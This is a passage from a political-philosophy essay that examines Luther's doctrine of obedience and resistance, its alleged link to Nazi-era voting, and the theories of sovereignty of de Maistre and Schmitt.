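Luther argues that a ruler's authority covers life, property and outward conduct, but not belief. No human being can save or damn a soul, so no human being should command one. A judge should not decide a case that he can neither see nor hear, and only God can see into a heart. Luther also thinks that force can make people say they believe something but cannot make them believe it, so it only turns timid people into liars. It even helps the heretics, because onlookers assume that someone who relies on force has no better argument.

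Hobbes's sovereign is under no such limit, and may censor books to keep the peace. Luther also rejects a milder argument for censorship, that a ruler may stop false teachers from misleading people as long as he forces no one to believe. He says that fighting heresy is the bishops' job, and that they may use only God's word to do it. But by 1530, in his commentary on Psalm 82, he was telling rulers to punish public blasphemy, which required someone to decide what counted as blasphemy.

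In 1523, Luther told subjects what to do if their prince ordered them to give up their New Testaments. They should answer that they owe him obedience in body and property, but that in this matter he is a tyrant who commands where he has no right. They must not hand over a single page. If officers search their houses and take the books by force, they must let them, because "outrage is not to be resisted but endured." If the prince seizes their property as a punishment, they should thank God for the chance to suffer.

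The duty to refuse goes beyond religion. Subjects who know that their prince is fighting an unjust war must not follow him, because no one has a duty to do wrong. If they have tried hard but cannot find out whether the war is just, they may obey with a clear conscience. Luther repeated the rule three years later in *Whether Soldiers, Too, Can Be Saved*, where he tells a soldier who is sure that his lord is in the wrong to "neither fight nor serve" (quoted on the website Steadfast Lutherans).

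Luther therefore lets ordinary people judge what their ruler commands, which Hobbes considered poisonous to a commonwealth, but he does not let them resist by force. Because subjects may judge his commands, Luther's prince is less than an absolute sovereign, though none of them may punish or remove him.

### Bad princes and the ban on revolt

Bodin and Hobbes admitted that a sovereign could be cruel, but Luther thought most rulers were bad. He writes that a wise prince is "a mighty rare bird", that an upright one is rarer still, and that princes are generally "the biggest fools or the worst scoundrels on earth". He accuses them of heaping tax upon tax and behaving worse than thieves. His premise would lead us to expect this. If there is scarcely one true Christian among thousands of people, the thousand or more territories that then made up Germany may not have had a single Christian ruler.

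Luther advises the rare prince who wants to be a Christian to trust nobody completely, not even an angel, because Lucifer was an angel too. The prince should let his officials act, but ride through the land and see for himself what they do, as a coachman trusts his horses but keeps hold of the reins. Luther says that an honest counsellor will welcome this scrutiny, and that one who takes offence wants to be lord himself.

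If nobody is good enough to go unwatched, and only dishonest people object to being watched, then this advice seems to apply to the prince too, but Luther leaves the watching of princes to God.

Luther forbids revolt partly because people are bad judges of their own cause. In *Temporal Authority*, an imagined questioner asks why he may not use the sword on his own behalf, provided he only means to punish evil. Luther replies that this is possible, as Samson showed, but very rare. Anyone who tries it without Samson's grace will wrongly tell himself that he is not seeking his own advantage. Even in worldly matters, Luther adds, force may come only after a legal condemnation. In 1525 he told rebellious peasants that no one may be judge in his own case.

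This is a good argument against private revenge that follows from the premise, since people with a corrupt will are likely to be good at excusing themselves. But a prince who settles a quarrel between himself and his subjects is also judging his own case. The principle requires a third party to judge, and at this stage Luther names no earthly one.

He also holds that vengeance belongs to God, as Paul writes shortly before telling the Romans to obey their rulers. Bad princes, he thinks, are God's hangmen, and a wicked world deserves them. "Frogs must have their storks," Luther says, alluding to the fable in which frogs ask for a king and get a stork that eats them. God will punish these princes when he chooses. Luther warned the princes in 1523 that people would not endure their tyranny much longer, and when the peasants protested two years later, he told the lords that God himself was against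 them. He still thought the peasants had no right to revolt. On his view, rebels can carry out God's punishment and sin by doing so, just as bad princes do. This position is consistent, but it gives a reason for patience only to people who share his confidence that God will punish bad rulers.

Luther also argues against revolt on grounds that don't depend on theology. In *Whether Soldiers*, he says that a mob has no idea of moderation, and that it is better to suffer wrong from one tyrant than from countless tyrants. Once people believe they may kill tyrants, they start calling anyone they dislike a tyrant, which was also Bodin's worry fifty years later. The next ruler may also be worse. Luther tells of a widow who prayed for her tyrant to live a long time. His grandfather had taken two of her cows, his father three and he four, and she was afraid of what his successor would take.

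Luther makes one exception, allowing people to depose a prince who has gone insane. He admits that it is difficult to answer the objection that a raging tyrant does more harm than a madman. He replies that a tyrant, unlike a madman, still has a conscience and may listen to advice, though Luther's own account of princes implies that this is rare.

The argument about mobs is the only one that evidence could overturn, because it depends on whether revolts or tyrants do more harm (see "Which is more dangerous, weak government or unchecked government?"). It also applies only to mobs and not to courts, which might have helped the widow with one cow left.

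### The Peasants' War

The question became practical early in 1525, when peasants in Swabia, in southern Germany, drew up twelve demands, including an end to serfdom and the right to choose their own pastors. They invoked Luther's name, according to *Primer on Luther's Politics* (2017). He answered with the *Admonition to Peace*, which scolded both lords and peasants and denied that Christians have a right to rebel. Both sides ignored it, and the fighting spread.

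Luther then wrote *Against the Robbing and Murdering Hordes of Peasants* (1525), which called on people to "smite, slay and stab" the rebels. The peasants had argued that God created all things free and common, and that all of them had received the same baptism. Luther replied that baptism frees the soul but leaves body and property subject to the emperor and the law of this world. He took this distinction between soul and property directly from his 1523 book, where he had used it to limit what princes could demand, and now used it to limit what serfs could demand.

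Luther's call to kill rebels is harder to reconcile with his earlier writing. He compares rebellion to a great fire that lays waste a whole country, and argues that anyone may kill an open rebel without waiting for a court, just as anyone may put out a fire. Two years earlier he had said that force must wait for a legal condemnation, but now he makes every bystander judge and executioner. He could answer that there is no time for a trial while the town is burning, but a subject could make the same argument against a prince who was burning villages.

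The princes won and took savage revenge. Luther had written while the rebels were still advancing, but his tract now read like a defence of the slaughter, and it offended many of his friends. In *Luther on Peasants and Princes*, Kolb (2017) disputes the usual textbook account of this episode. He argues that Luther cared about public order and justice rather than about peasants or princes as such, and that he wanted both to repent. *Temporal Authority* and the *Admonition* support Kolb's view of Luther's intentions. Luther's advice was still lopsided, since he told the lords to mend their ways but told everyone to kill the rebels.

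### Armed defence against the emperor

Peasants were only subjects, but the German princes were rulers who were also subjects of the emperor, Charles V. In his introduction to *Whether Soldiers*, Luther's translator Charles Jacobs explains that Luther judged wars by the feudal rank of the two sides. For Luther, a war of inferiors against a superior was never right, a war between equals might be right if it was defensive, and a superior who fought inferiors was only doing police work. So the elector of Saxony (its ruler, and one of the princes who chose the emperor) could defend its Protestants against a Catholic prince but not against the emperor. Luther therefore opposed plans for a defensive league of Protestant princes.

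In *Temporal Authority*, Luther told any prince attacked by his overlord to "let him who takes, take". As late as March 1530, he and his colleagues advised Elector John that an emperor who broke his oath was still emperor. They compared a prince who resisted such an emperor to a mayor of the Saxon town of Torgau who used force to defend the townspeople against the elector himself.

Later that year the imperial Diet at Augsburg rejected the Protestants' statement of faith, and it looked as if Charles might restore Catholicism by force. In October the elector's lawyers met Luther and other theologians at Torgau. The lawyers argued from Roman and church law that people may resist a judge who acts outside his jurisdiction, or who carries out a sentence while an appeal is pending, if the harm would be irreparable. They said that the emperor had no jurisdiction over faith and that the Protestants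 had appealed to a church council. Philip of Hesse, another Protestant prince, preferred the constitutional argument that the emperor held office on conditions the princes could enforce. The electors had set a precedent of sorts when they deposed Emperor Wenceslaus in 1400.

Luther and his colleagues gave way, though on narrow grounds. They had always taught Christians to obey the civil law. Lawyers now told them that the civil law itself allowed resistance in a case like this, and they could find nothing in scripture against this argument. *Martin Luther on the Legitimacy of Resisting the Emperor* (Raley, 2022) cites the historian Eike Wolgast, according to whom Luther submitted to the jurists reluctantly and never truly accepted the constitutional argument.

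His next book on the subject, *A Warning to My Dear German People* (1531), supports that reading. Luther says it is not a preacher's job to encourage war or even to justify self-defence. But if the "papists" attack, he will not reprove those who fight back or let anyone call them seditious, and he refers them to the lawyers for a better word. He then narrows the meaning of rebellion to exclude simple lawbreaking. A rebel refuses to submit to government and law and tries to overthrow them so that he can rule, as the radical preacher Thomas Müntzer had done in the Peasants' War.

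By that standard, Luther thinks the Catholic party comes closer to rebellion than the Protestants do. It had condemned the Protestants at Augsburg after hardly hearing them, and had refused them a written copy of the case against them. He points out that even God let Adam reply before condemning him. But Luther's new definition might also have cleared many of the peasants of 1525, who had wanted lighter burdens and a pastor of their own choosing, not to govern anyone.

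In 1539, with both sides mobilised for war, Luther went further and argued, as Raley recounts, that the emperor was the hired soldier of the pope, whom he called the Antichrist and a "Beerwolff", a sort of werewolf. In theses for a university disputation, he argued that God had established three orders, the church, the state and the household, and that the pope belonged to none of them and was the enemy of all. He compared the pope to a werewolf attacking a village. The villagers do not wait for a judge to pass sentence, and they may also fight anyone who defends the werewolf, including an emperor.

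Raley maintains that Luther consistently insisted on obeying legitimate authority from the 1520s until his death. Luther's attitude to Duke George of Saxony is good evidence for this. George was a Catholic and a determined opponent, yet the historian Luise Schorn-Schütte observes that Luther never questioned the obedience people owed the duke. Ordinary subjects of a hostile prince still had to refuse his wicked orders and accept the punishment.

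Luther's position changed greatly at Torgau. In 1523 he held that only God could hold the emperor to account, but after 1530 he conceded that human law could let princes stop the emperor by force. He could concede this without contradicting himself because, unlike Hobbes, he had never argued that order collapses unless someone is beyond judgement. He had denied that private people, or inferiors with no legal right, could judge a ruler. His ban on resistance therefore depends a good deal on what the law is, and a constitution that allowed a court or a parliament to remove a ruler would meet most of his objections.

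The werewolf argument has no such safeguard, since anyone convinced that his ruler serves the Antichrist can use it. Pastors in the Lutheran city of Magdeburg built on Luther's late writings to defend resistance in 1550, and Calvinists, including the Huguenots whom Bodin was trying to answer, later took up their case.

### Lutheran obedience and Hitler

Many people have nonetheless blamed Luther for German obedience in the 1930s. They argue that centuries of teaching about two kingdoms had accustomed Protestants to leave politics to the state and obey whoever ran it. In 1939 the Swiss Reformed theologian Karl Barth, who had lost his chair at Bonn under the Nazis, wrote that the German people were suffering from Luther's error about the relation between worldly and spiritual power. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr also criticised Luther's politics (see "The same premise as a case for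 checks: Spinoza, Locke, Hume, Kant and Niebuhr"). Luther's violent late writings against the Jews, which Nazi propagandists used, are a separate matter.

German Protestants voted for Hitler far more often than Catholics did. It is harder to show that religion was the reason, because Protestant and Catholic districts also differed economically. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2014), in *Elite Influence?*, addressed this problem using the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, which let each territorial lord choose his subjects' religion. The distribution of Protestants and Catholics in the 1930s still resembled the one those choices had produced. Because the choices had nothing to do with the Depression, Spenkuch and Tillmann used them to separate the effect of religion from that of local economic conditions.

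This works only if the lords' choices did not affect voting in 1932 in some other way, such as by making Protestant territories richer, and nobody can prove that. But Spenkuch and Tillmann calculated that religion would still matter unless such a side effect was larger than 12.5 percentage points, which would be very large. They estimated that Catholics were about 28 percentage points less likely than Protestants to vote Nazi in November 1932, when the party won 33.1% of the vote.

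Spencer (2020), in *Article Note*, summarises the revised version that Spenkuch and Tillmann published in 2018. A county's religious composition alone accounts for about 58% of the variation in the Nazi vote. Protestants outnumbered Catholics by two to one in the population but by about eight to one among Nazi voters, so a Protestant was roughly four times as likely as a Catholic to have voted for the party.

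Spenkuch and Tillmann attribute the gap between Catholic and Protestant voting more to Catholic bishops than to Luther. After the Nazis' success in the election of September 1930, the German bishops forbade Catholics to join the party or vote for it, and threatened to excommunicate those who did. To test whether this mattered, Spenkuch and Tillmann located 138 priests who had openly sympathised with the Nazis in spite of their bishops. In communities within ten miles of such a priest, the gap was 32% to 41% smaller. They add in *Who voted (and didn't) for Hitler, and why?* (2017) that Catholic resistance crumbled once the bishops took a position favourable to Hitler.

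The result about the priests is suggestive, but these priests may have been bolder, or more numerous, where parishioners already liked the Nazis. Catholics were also just as likely as Protestants to vote Communist, although the Church warned them against that too. Spenkuch and Tillmann suggest that Catholics tempted by the Nazis could accept the Catholic Centre Party as a second choice because it stood somewhat right of centre, while those tempted by the Communists could not.

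None of this tests the doctrine of obedience directly. In 1932 the Nazis were an opposition party trying to destroy the existing state. A Lutheran who took Romans 13 literally owed obedience to the republic they were attacking, so voting for them was not submission to authority. The study also compares Catholics with Protestants in general, without separating out those who believed in two kingdoms.

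A weaker charge is still plausible, that Luther's teaching encouraged the Protestant Church to stay out of politics. In their 2014 paper, Spenkuch and Tillmann describe that church as politically neutral while the Catholic bishops campaigned. Luther's teaching may have contributed to this neutrality, but other things may have too. Catholics had their own political party and bitter memories of Bismarck's campaign against their church in the 1870s, and Protestants had neither.

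Becker and Voth (2022), in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, offer a different religious explanation. They find that the Nazis did better where Christianity had shallow roots, which they trace to the way it spread in the Middle Ages and to the survival of pagan practices. They argue that Nazism, with its rituals and promises of redemption, worked as a substitute religion. If they are right, Nazism succeeded partly because too few Germans took any church seriously, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that they followed Luther too closely.

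The charge fits better after 1933, when Hitler was the authority and pastors had to decide what they owed him. In May 1934 Lutheran, Reformed and United church representatives met at Barmen and adopted a declaration written largely by Barth. Luther could have agreed in 1523 with two of its statements, that God has given the state the task of providing for justice and peace, by force if necessary, in a world not yet redeemed, and that the state cannot become the single, total order of human life.

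Two weeks later a group of Lutheran theologians, among them Werner Elert and Paul Althaus, replied from Ansbach. They wrote that God's law binds people to the natural orders in which they live, such as family, nation and race. They thanked God for giving Germany its Führer as a "pious and faithful" ruler, a phrase from Luther's *Small Catechism*. They kept Luther's belief that government is a gift from God but dropped his expectation that the ruler would be a scoundrel. So Lutherans could find support in Luther either for welcoming Hitler's state or for limiting it. The Barmen declaration defended the church, but it neither called for resistance to the regime nor mentioned the Jews.

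Eivind Berggrav, the Lutheran bishop of Oslo, argued during the German occupation in 1941 that Luther taught a duty to disobey. He reasoned that God gives rulers authority to uphold justice, so a ruler who destroys the law cannot claim the obedience that Paul describes. In February 1942 Norway's bishops resigned their state offices but went on serving as pastors, and at Easter most of the clergy followed them. Vidkun Quisling's collaborationist government arrested Berggrav and held him in a cabin outside Oslo until near the end of the war.

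The Norwegian clergy refused to serve and accepted the consequences without using force, which is more or less what Luther had told the owners of forbidden New Testaments to do. They also had an advantage over German pastors. Quisling owed his position to a foreign army, so Norwegians could deny that he was their lawful ruler, whereas the president had appointed Hitler chancellor.

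## De Maistre: original sin, punishment and a power without appeal

Luther expected princes to be scoundrels and told their subjects to put up with them. Joseph de Maistre (1753–1821), a Catholic who blamed Protestants for much of what had gone wrong in Europe, also told subjects not to revolt, but he wanted them to regard their rulers with awe. He believed that government depends on this awe, and that people who argue freely about their rulers soon stop obeying them.

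De Maistre came to this view fairly late. The historian Richard Lebrun, in his introduction to a 1974 translation of *Considerations on France*, describes him before the Revolution as a reforming magistrate from Chambéry in French-speaking Savoy, then part of the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia. He was a Freemason, sat on commissions that let peasants buy out their feudal dues, and hoped in 1788 that the French magistrates would lead a moderate reform. The events of the summer of 1789 turned him against the Revolution. After a French army invaded Savoy in 1792, he settled in Lausanne and began to write against the Revolution.

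In the *Considerations* (1797), de Maistre argued that God was using the Revolution to punish France and prepare the return of its monarchy, and that the revolutionaries were only his instruments. He even thought that Robespierre, whom he called a monster, had been the only means of saving France from its foreign enemies.

### A being both social and evil

De Maistre agreed with the many Enlightenment writers who thought people were naturally sociable, but also with Hobbes, who thought they were dangerous to one another. As Garrard (1996) shows in *Joseph de Maistre's Civilization and Its Discontents*, he described man as "a being both social and evil". In his view, people are made for society because they are reasonable, but original sin makes them insatiable for power and makes them want whatever they do not have.

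De Maistre rejected Hobbes's state of nature. He thought history showed people living only in society, so they could never have entered it by agreement. But he thought Hobbes was right about life inside society, which he considered a state of war that magistrates hold in check. If several people want the same thing, someone above them has to decide who gets it. In *The Pope* (1819) he writes that people need rulers for the same reason they need courts, because "wherever there is no sentence there is combat."

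Rulers are sinners too, an objection that De Maistre answers more directly than Hobbes or Luther did. He claims that people at least intend to be just when they have no personal stake in a matter, and that a king has no stake in most of his subjects' quarrels. He adds that even the most dissolute prince lets his courts prosecute crimes that do not concern him.

To see how strong this answer is, suppose the people of a small kingdom have 1,000 quarrels a year. Without a sovereign, they have to settle these themselves, so an interested party decides every one. If a king with a stake in 20 of the quarrels judges them all, an interested party decides only those 20, so a corrupt man can be a useful judge of other people's affairs.

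But the argument doesn't justify exempting the other 20 from judgment. A court that could overrule the king only where he had a stake would leave him free to settle the remaining 980. The 20 may also include the wars, the taxes and the trials of his critics, and so do more harm than all the rest. De Maistre also assumes a rather mild kind of sin. A king who is just whenever he has nothing to gain is self-interested, while man in de Maistre's *St Petersburg Dialogues* (1821) kills for the sake of killing.

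De Maistre concludes that because people could not have chosen to do without a government, their will counts for nothing in setting one up. This does not follow. People can need a government and still have some say in which kind they get, just as most people have some say in what they eat though nobody chooses to need food.

De Maistre also denies that the king exists only for the sake of the people. He compares king and people to the mainspring and balance of a watch, which exist for each other and to tell the time. In the same way, he thinks, king and people exist so that there can be sovereignty. Lebrun (1967), in *Joseph de Maistre, how Catholic a Reaction?*, takes this to mean that de Maistre regarded political authority as an end in itself, whereas Thomas Aquinas thought that laws should serve the common good. If Lebrun is right, de Maistre has no basis for saying that a government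 is working badly, as long as somebody rules.

### Why government must be beyond discussion

De Maistre developed his case against political argument in the *Study on Sovereignty*, a reply to Rousseau's *Social Contract* that he never published. He thinks that individual reason produces only disagreement. Anyone can find an argument against any law, and if everyone judges the principles of government for himself, the result is anarchy. People therefore need beliefs that they hold before examining them. He calls these beliefs prejudices, but does not mean that they are false. He describes government as "a true religion" with its own dogmas, mysteries and priests, and he thinks open discussion destroys it.

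De Maistre's evidence is that the institutions hardest to justify last the longest. Isaiah Berlin gives several of his examples, including hereditary monarchy, in an essay published in The New York Review of Books in 1990. According to de Maistre, 66 hereditary kings governed France adequately for fifteen hundred years, while Poland elected its kings and fared badly, even though electing the best man seems more sensible than a system in which a wise king may be succeeded by a foolish son. He concludes that people can use reason to take apart anything others have built by reason, so only what seems mysterious or divine will last.

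De Maistre has a point, because a rule has little force if people reopen it whenever it hurts them. But he picked examples that suited him, and Poland also had three powerful neighbours. He was badly wrong about the United States, whose people had debated a written constitution in public. In the *Considerations* he offered odds of a thousand to one that the Americans would not build their new capital, or would not call it Washington, or that Congress would not sit there, but Congress moved in three years later.

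In a later instalment in The New York Review of Books, Berlin explains how de Maistre dealt with such exceptions. De Maistre argued that the American constitution worked because it rested on England's unwritten one, and that the English constitution worked because God had guided the people who made it. Explanations like these could reconcile his theory with any constitution.

De Maistre's position is also awkward because he argues in print that people should not argue about government. If he convinces a reader that awe of kings is useful, the reader has already begun to examine that awe. In 1793 he published letters urging the Savoyards to stay loyal to their king, in which he admitted that royalism had once been an instinct and was now a science. Lebrun observes in his introduction to the *Considerations* that de Maistre was appealing to their enlightened self-interest. De Maistre burned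 the manuscript five years later, but he never really escaped the problem.

### The executioner and the altar

In the first of the *St Petersburg Dialogues*, de Maistre describes an executioner who breaks criminals on the wheel. He ties his victim to a cross, smashes his bones with a bar and tangles the limbs in the spokes. He congratulates himself that nobody does it better, goes home, eats his dinner and sleeps. His neighbours have moved away to avoid seeing him, and an official throws him his pay from a distance. Yet de Maistre calls him "the terror and the bond of human association", without whom thrones would fall and society would disappear.

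Berlin, who detested de Maistre's politics, thought the passage expressed a real conviction that only the terror of authority can save people from themselves, rather than mere relish for cruelty. De Maistre thought sinful people would ignore the law without the force the executioner supplies. The executioner also exemplifies the mystery that de Maistre finds in all authority. People accept that he may kill when anyone else would be committing murder, but they shun him, while they cheer soldiers who kill thousands of innocent men.

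In his 1967 article, Lebrun points out that de Maistre requires little of the law that the executioner enforces. For de Maistre, a servant who steals from his master, knowing that the law prescribes death for this, has no right to complain. Aquinas, by contrast, made the justice of a law depend on its agreement with reason.

The passage shows at most that society needs punishment. It gives no reason to exempt the sovereign, because an executioner works for whoever controls the courts. Charles-Henri Sanson, who had been Louis XVI's executioner, guillotined the king in January 1793.

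The seventh dialogue of *Les Soirées de Saint-Pétersbourg* extends the violence to all of nature. At the start, a Knight asks a Senator to read something about war. *A Voice out of the Whirlwind*, in Hungarian Conservative, identifies the third speaker, a Count, as de Maistre's mouthpiece and says the other two soften his statements. The dialogue's famous passage on slaughter may therefore not be exactly de Maistre's own view, but he had written a chapter in the same spirit in the *Considerations*.

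De Maistre writes that in every class of animals, some live by eating others. Humans kill animals of every kind, for food and clothing but also for ornament and amusement. Only humans are left to kill humans, which they do in war. He calls the whole earth an altar on which every living thing must die until evil itself is extinct.

The altar matters because de Maistre thinks that blood atones for guilt, and that the innocent can atone for the guilty, as Louis XVI did. Elsewhere in the passage, which Garrard quotes at length, de Maistre connects war with the scaffold, arguing that there would be no war if courts punished all the guilty. Because courts reach only a few and often spare even those, war supplies the remaining punishment, so lenient judges help make war necessary.

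No evidence could count against de Maistre's claim that bloodshed atones for guilt, because he has no way to measure the guilt apart from the deaths. On his theory, a war that kills 500,000 people shows ten times as much guilt as one that kills 50,000. The theory also weakens his case for strong government. He says that a bad sovereign is better than none because anarchy is bloodier, but if bloodshed atones for guilt, less of it is not obviously better.

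De Maistre also noticed how readily people go to war. Peter the Great sent thousands of soldiers to die in one defeat after another without facing a rebellion, but he came close to one when he tried to shave off his nobles' beards. De Maistre takes this to show that self-interest does not govern people, which is a fair objection to Hobbes, whose subjects obey to stay alive. But it also makes the executioner less important, because people who will die on command but rebel over a beard are not obeying mainly from fear of death.

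### A judgment no one can appeal

De Maistre opens *The Pope* with his best-known claim, that infallibility in the Church and sovereignty in the state are "perfectly synonymous". He meant that appeals have to stop somewhere and that nobody may lawfully tell the last judge he is wrong, though he accepted that kings make mistakes. The loser of a lawsuit always thinks the verdict unjust. If he could appeal for ever, nobody's property would be secure, and de Maistre thought that would be worse than an unjust verdict.

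De Maistre says it makes no practical difference whether a ruler cannot err or nobody may accuse him of error. If a country's highest court awards a field to the wrong brother, for example, that brother legally owns it, even if everyone in the village knows the ruling is wrong. By this reasoning, the pope would be infallible as the highest tribunal even if God had promised him nothing. As a Catholic, de Maistre believed that God did protect the Church from error, but he claimed no such protection for kings.

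He applies the rule to every form of government. He says that the English king has limited powers, but that when King, Lords and Commons agree, they can do anything and nobody can lawfully stop them.

De Maistre is right that disputes have to end, but a ruler can have the last word without being beyond judgement himself. Even if the court's decision about the field is final, parliament can still change the law for later cases or dismiss a judge who took a bribe. To rule this out, De Maistre must also claim that whoever could dismiss the judge would be the real sovereign (see "Does order need one final authority that no one can judge?"). The Spanish Catholic Juan Donoso Cortés and later Carl Schmitt took up his idea of a decision without appeal (see "Schmitt: the dangerous human being and the ruler who decides the exception").

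### The pope as a check on kings

In the second book of *The Pope*, de Maistre asks how to restrain sovereign power without destroying it, which he calls the greatest problem Europe has to solve. He admits that absolute power has great drawbacks, and quotes the biblical warning that a king will take his people's children, fields and flocks. But he says that wise men begin revolutions and fools finish them, and he thinks a right of resistance is too vague to use. Its defenders agree that only tyranny justifies it, but cannot say how many cruel acts make a tyrant or who decides.

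De Maistre's own solution starts from the idea that every general law needs exceptions. The law requiring subjects to obey is a good one, but it may look faulty under a ruler like Nero. Subjects who break it weaken it for the next king, whereas those who ask someone with the proper authority to excuse them acknowledge that it binds them. Subjects swear their allegiance before God, so de Maistre argues that the pope can release them from the oath, as popes occasionally did in the Middle Ages. He compares this to a court that takes a child from a cruel father without denying that fathers have authority.

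He also gives practical reasons for choosing the pope:

- The pope is old, unmarried and a priest, which de Maistre thinks rules out 99 in 100 of the errors and passions that disturb states.
- He lives far away and asks nothing for himself.
- He is one known person, so rules can govern how he uses the power, whereas a people can resist only by insurrection.
- He would use it rarely, since by de Maistre's count popes had deposed only two or three princes, all of them elected rather than hereditary.

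De Maistre argues that papal depositions of kings made kings more sacred, because they taught people that no human power could touch a king. He contrasts the popes with Luther, and quotes Luther's remark that princes are mostly fools and knaves as proof that Protestants despised authority. This is unfair to Luther, who had told subjects never to rebel against such princes, while de Maistre was explaining how subjects might lawfully be rid of them.

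De Maistre says he is not advocating a papal right over kings, and only wants to show that people who admire constitutions have no grounds for sneering at medieval popes. But he adds that if sovereigns must have legal limits, he would gladly entrust humanity's interests to the pope.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with the first chapter of the same book, where de Maistre says that anyone entitled to tell the pope he is wrong would also be entitled to disobey him, which would end the pope's supremacy. He argues similarly against written constitutions, because whoever could enforce one against the king would be the real sovereign. By that reasoning, a pope who can depose kings is the real sovereign. Kings would be subordinate to him, much as Bodin's German emperor was to the Diet, so the position would be consistent but kings would no longer be absolute.

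De Maistre prefers to say that each king is absolute only within the limits set by his country's fundamental laws, and that the pope acts only when a king oversteps them. But a constitutional court could describe its own role the same way. His practical reasons would also fit a court quite well, since judges, like popes, can be old, distant and disinterested.

Popes were not always disinterested, though De Maistre praises them for never using their influence to enlarge their own territory unjustly. He mentions that Julius II acquired Parma by treaty and that the papacy soon lost it. The papacy lost it because a later pope, Paul III, gave it to his own illegitimate son in 1545.

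A papal ruling would also need someone to enforce it. Releasing subjects from their oath would not remove a king without an uprising or a foreign army, both of which de Maistre hoped to avoid. In 1809 Pius VII excommunicated those who had seized his territories for Napoleon, and French soldiers arrested the pope within a month.

### Berlin's charge of fascism

Berlin argues that de Maistre belongs less to the Middle Ages than to the twentieth century, and in the last instalment calls him "a precursor of fascists". De Maistre's enemies, whom he lumped together as "the sect", included Protestants, Freemasons, scientists, democrats, lawyers and journalists. Berlin calls this the first precise list of the enemies of the movement that culminated in fascism. He also cites de Maistre's wish that the individual should lose himself in the nation as a river loses itself in the ocean. As an envoy in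 St Petersburg, de Maistre advised the Russians to delay freeing the serfs and to slow the spread of science.

Berlin qualifies the charge linking de Maistre to fascism. He says de Maistre wanted a despotic theocratic monarchy, closer to Franco's Spain or Salazar's Portugal than to Mussolini's Italy. He also finds few traces of de Maistre's influence outside certain Catholic circles until long after his death. So the charge rests more on resemblance than on proof that fascists learned from him.

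Garrard complains in a footnote that Berlin does not develop the argument. That is a little harsh, but Garrard's comparison with Freud is a useful corrective. Freud also believed that aggression is inborn and that civilisation has to restrain it by force, and few people would call him a fascist. Garrard does not present de Maistre as harmless, however, and shows that he preferred any sovereign, even Robespierre, to none.

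Upton (2008), in *The Constitutional Thought of Joseph de Maistre*, objects that Berlin takes de Maistre out of his historical setting. Gore was already part of this kind of writing: in 1785 another opponent of the Enlightenment, Charles-Louis Richard, had imagined the philosophers drinking the blood of kings. This addresses de Maistre's style but not his politics, which Upton places in a mainstream constitutional tradition that runs from Bodin and Hobbes to Schmitt and Michael Oakeshott. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party, so belonging to that tradition does not settle whether Berlin is right about de Maistre's politics. Upton also says that de Maistre distrusted absolutism, but he is describing de Maistre as a magistrate before the Revolution.

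Lebrun's 1967 article predates Berlin's charge but bears on it. Lebrun traces de Maistre's idea of absolute sovereignty to modern writers rather than to Catholic tradition, and notes that de Maistre quoted with approval Rousseau's claim that limiting sovereign authority destroys it. De Maistre never denied that natural and divine law bind a ruler, but his mature work hardly mentions natural law. Bodin, who was just as sure that subjects could not judge their king, said much more about what a king may not do.

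De Maistre was nonetheless sincerely opposed to arbitrary rule. He held that a king of France could not change the fundamental laws, and that nobody can invent a constitution, just as people can plant a tree but cannot create one. He condemned the Jacobins for trying to remake a nation by force of will, and the same objection would apply to any other party that tried. To that extent Berlin is wrong about de Maistre's programme, though he is right that de Maistre wanted a public that did not ask questions.

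De Maistre offers little help to the subjects of a ruler who ignores both the fundamental laws and the pope. In a footnote to *The Pope*, he makes an exception for a sovereign who commands a crime and suggests that some kinds of resistance fall short of revolt, but says he would rather not go into details.

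## Schmitt: the dangerous human being and the ruler who decides the exception

De Maistre thought that disputes end only when somebody gives a judgment that no one can appeal. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) agreed, but Germany had just abolished its monarchies, so someone other than a king would have to give that judgment. Schmitt was a professor of constitutional law from a devout Catholic family. He made his name under the Weimar Republic, the democracy Germans founded after losing the First World War. In the republic's last years he argued that its president should have wide emergency powers.

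### Who decides when the rules stop applying

Schmitt opens *Political Theology* (1922, translated in 1985) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He uses "exception" to mean an emergency that existing law does not foresee and cannot govern, a danger to the state so extreme that someone suspends the whole legal order to meet it. Ordinary emergency decrees do not count, because they follow rules of their own. The sovereign decides whether such a danger exists and what to do about it.

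Schmitt argues that no rule can settle whether an emergency exists, because lawmakers cannot describe every emergency in advance. Suppose a constitution lets the president put soldiers on the streets after an invasion or an armed revolt. Then the banks fail, the unpaid police stay home, and looters empty the shops, but nobody has invaded or revolted. The drafters could have added "or any comparable danger", but someone would still have to decide whether absent police are comparable to an invasion. Schmitt concludes that a constitution can at most indicate who may act.

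Schmitt also argues that rules work only in normal conditions, and that there "exists no norm that is applicable to chaos." A law giving tenants three months' notice is little use unless courts and bailiffs are working. Somebody has to create those conditions, and he thinks whoever does so needs no legal authorisation.

The people in a conflict will not agree on when conditions are normal. Schmitt observes that every party says it wants the general good, and he thinks the war of all against all consists in this. According to Schmitt, Bodin saw the consequence and held that a prince must normally keep his promises to the Estates but not under urgent necessity, because a prince who had to consult them first would not be sovereign.

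The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* sets out one objection, that the law contains rules about who may decide as well as what to decide. Someone who declares an emergency may therefore be using a legal power with legal limits. Some limits don't require lawmakers to foresee the particular emergency. For example, a rule that every declaration of emergency lapses after 30 days unless parliament renews it applies equally to floods, coups and bank failures.

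Schmitt replies that time limits and mutual controls make the question of sovereignty less important without removing it. He is right that a bad enough emergency could break any limit. But a limit that fails in the worst emergency may still hold in all the others, and a court can later try an official who broke it without good reason. The encyclopedia entry points out that in many democracies today nobody could successfully suspend the whole law, yet it would be odd to say that these democracies have no legal order.

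Schmitt's definition also blurs the difference between power and right. According to the same entry, he thinks a person can be sovereign without constitutional recognition, simply by being able to suspend the law and restore order by force. A general whose troops obey him might qualify. The definition may help predict who will win a struggle for power, but it gives no reason to think the winner ought to rule.

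### Donoso Cortés and the end of legitimate kings

Schmitt admired the Spanish diplomat Juan Donoso Cortés (1809–1853) for recognising that the age of kings was over. Donoso had been a liberal until the European revolutions of 1848 turned him against liberalism. In January 1849 he defended General Narváez's government, which had suspended constitutional guarantees, in a speech to the Spanish parliament, the *Discurso sobre la dictadura* ("Speech on Dictatorship"). An opposition speaker had demanded legality in all circumstances. Donoso answered that laws are made for societies, so he wanted legality when it was enough to save society, and dictatorship when it was not.

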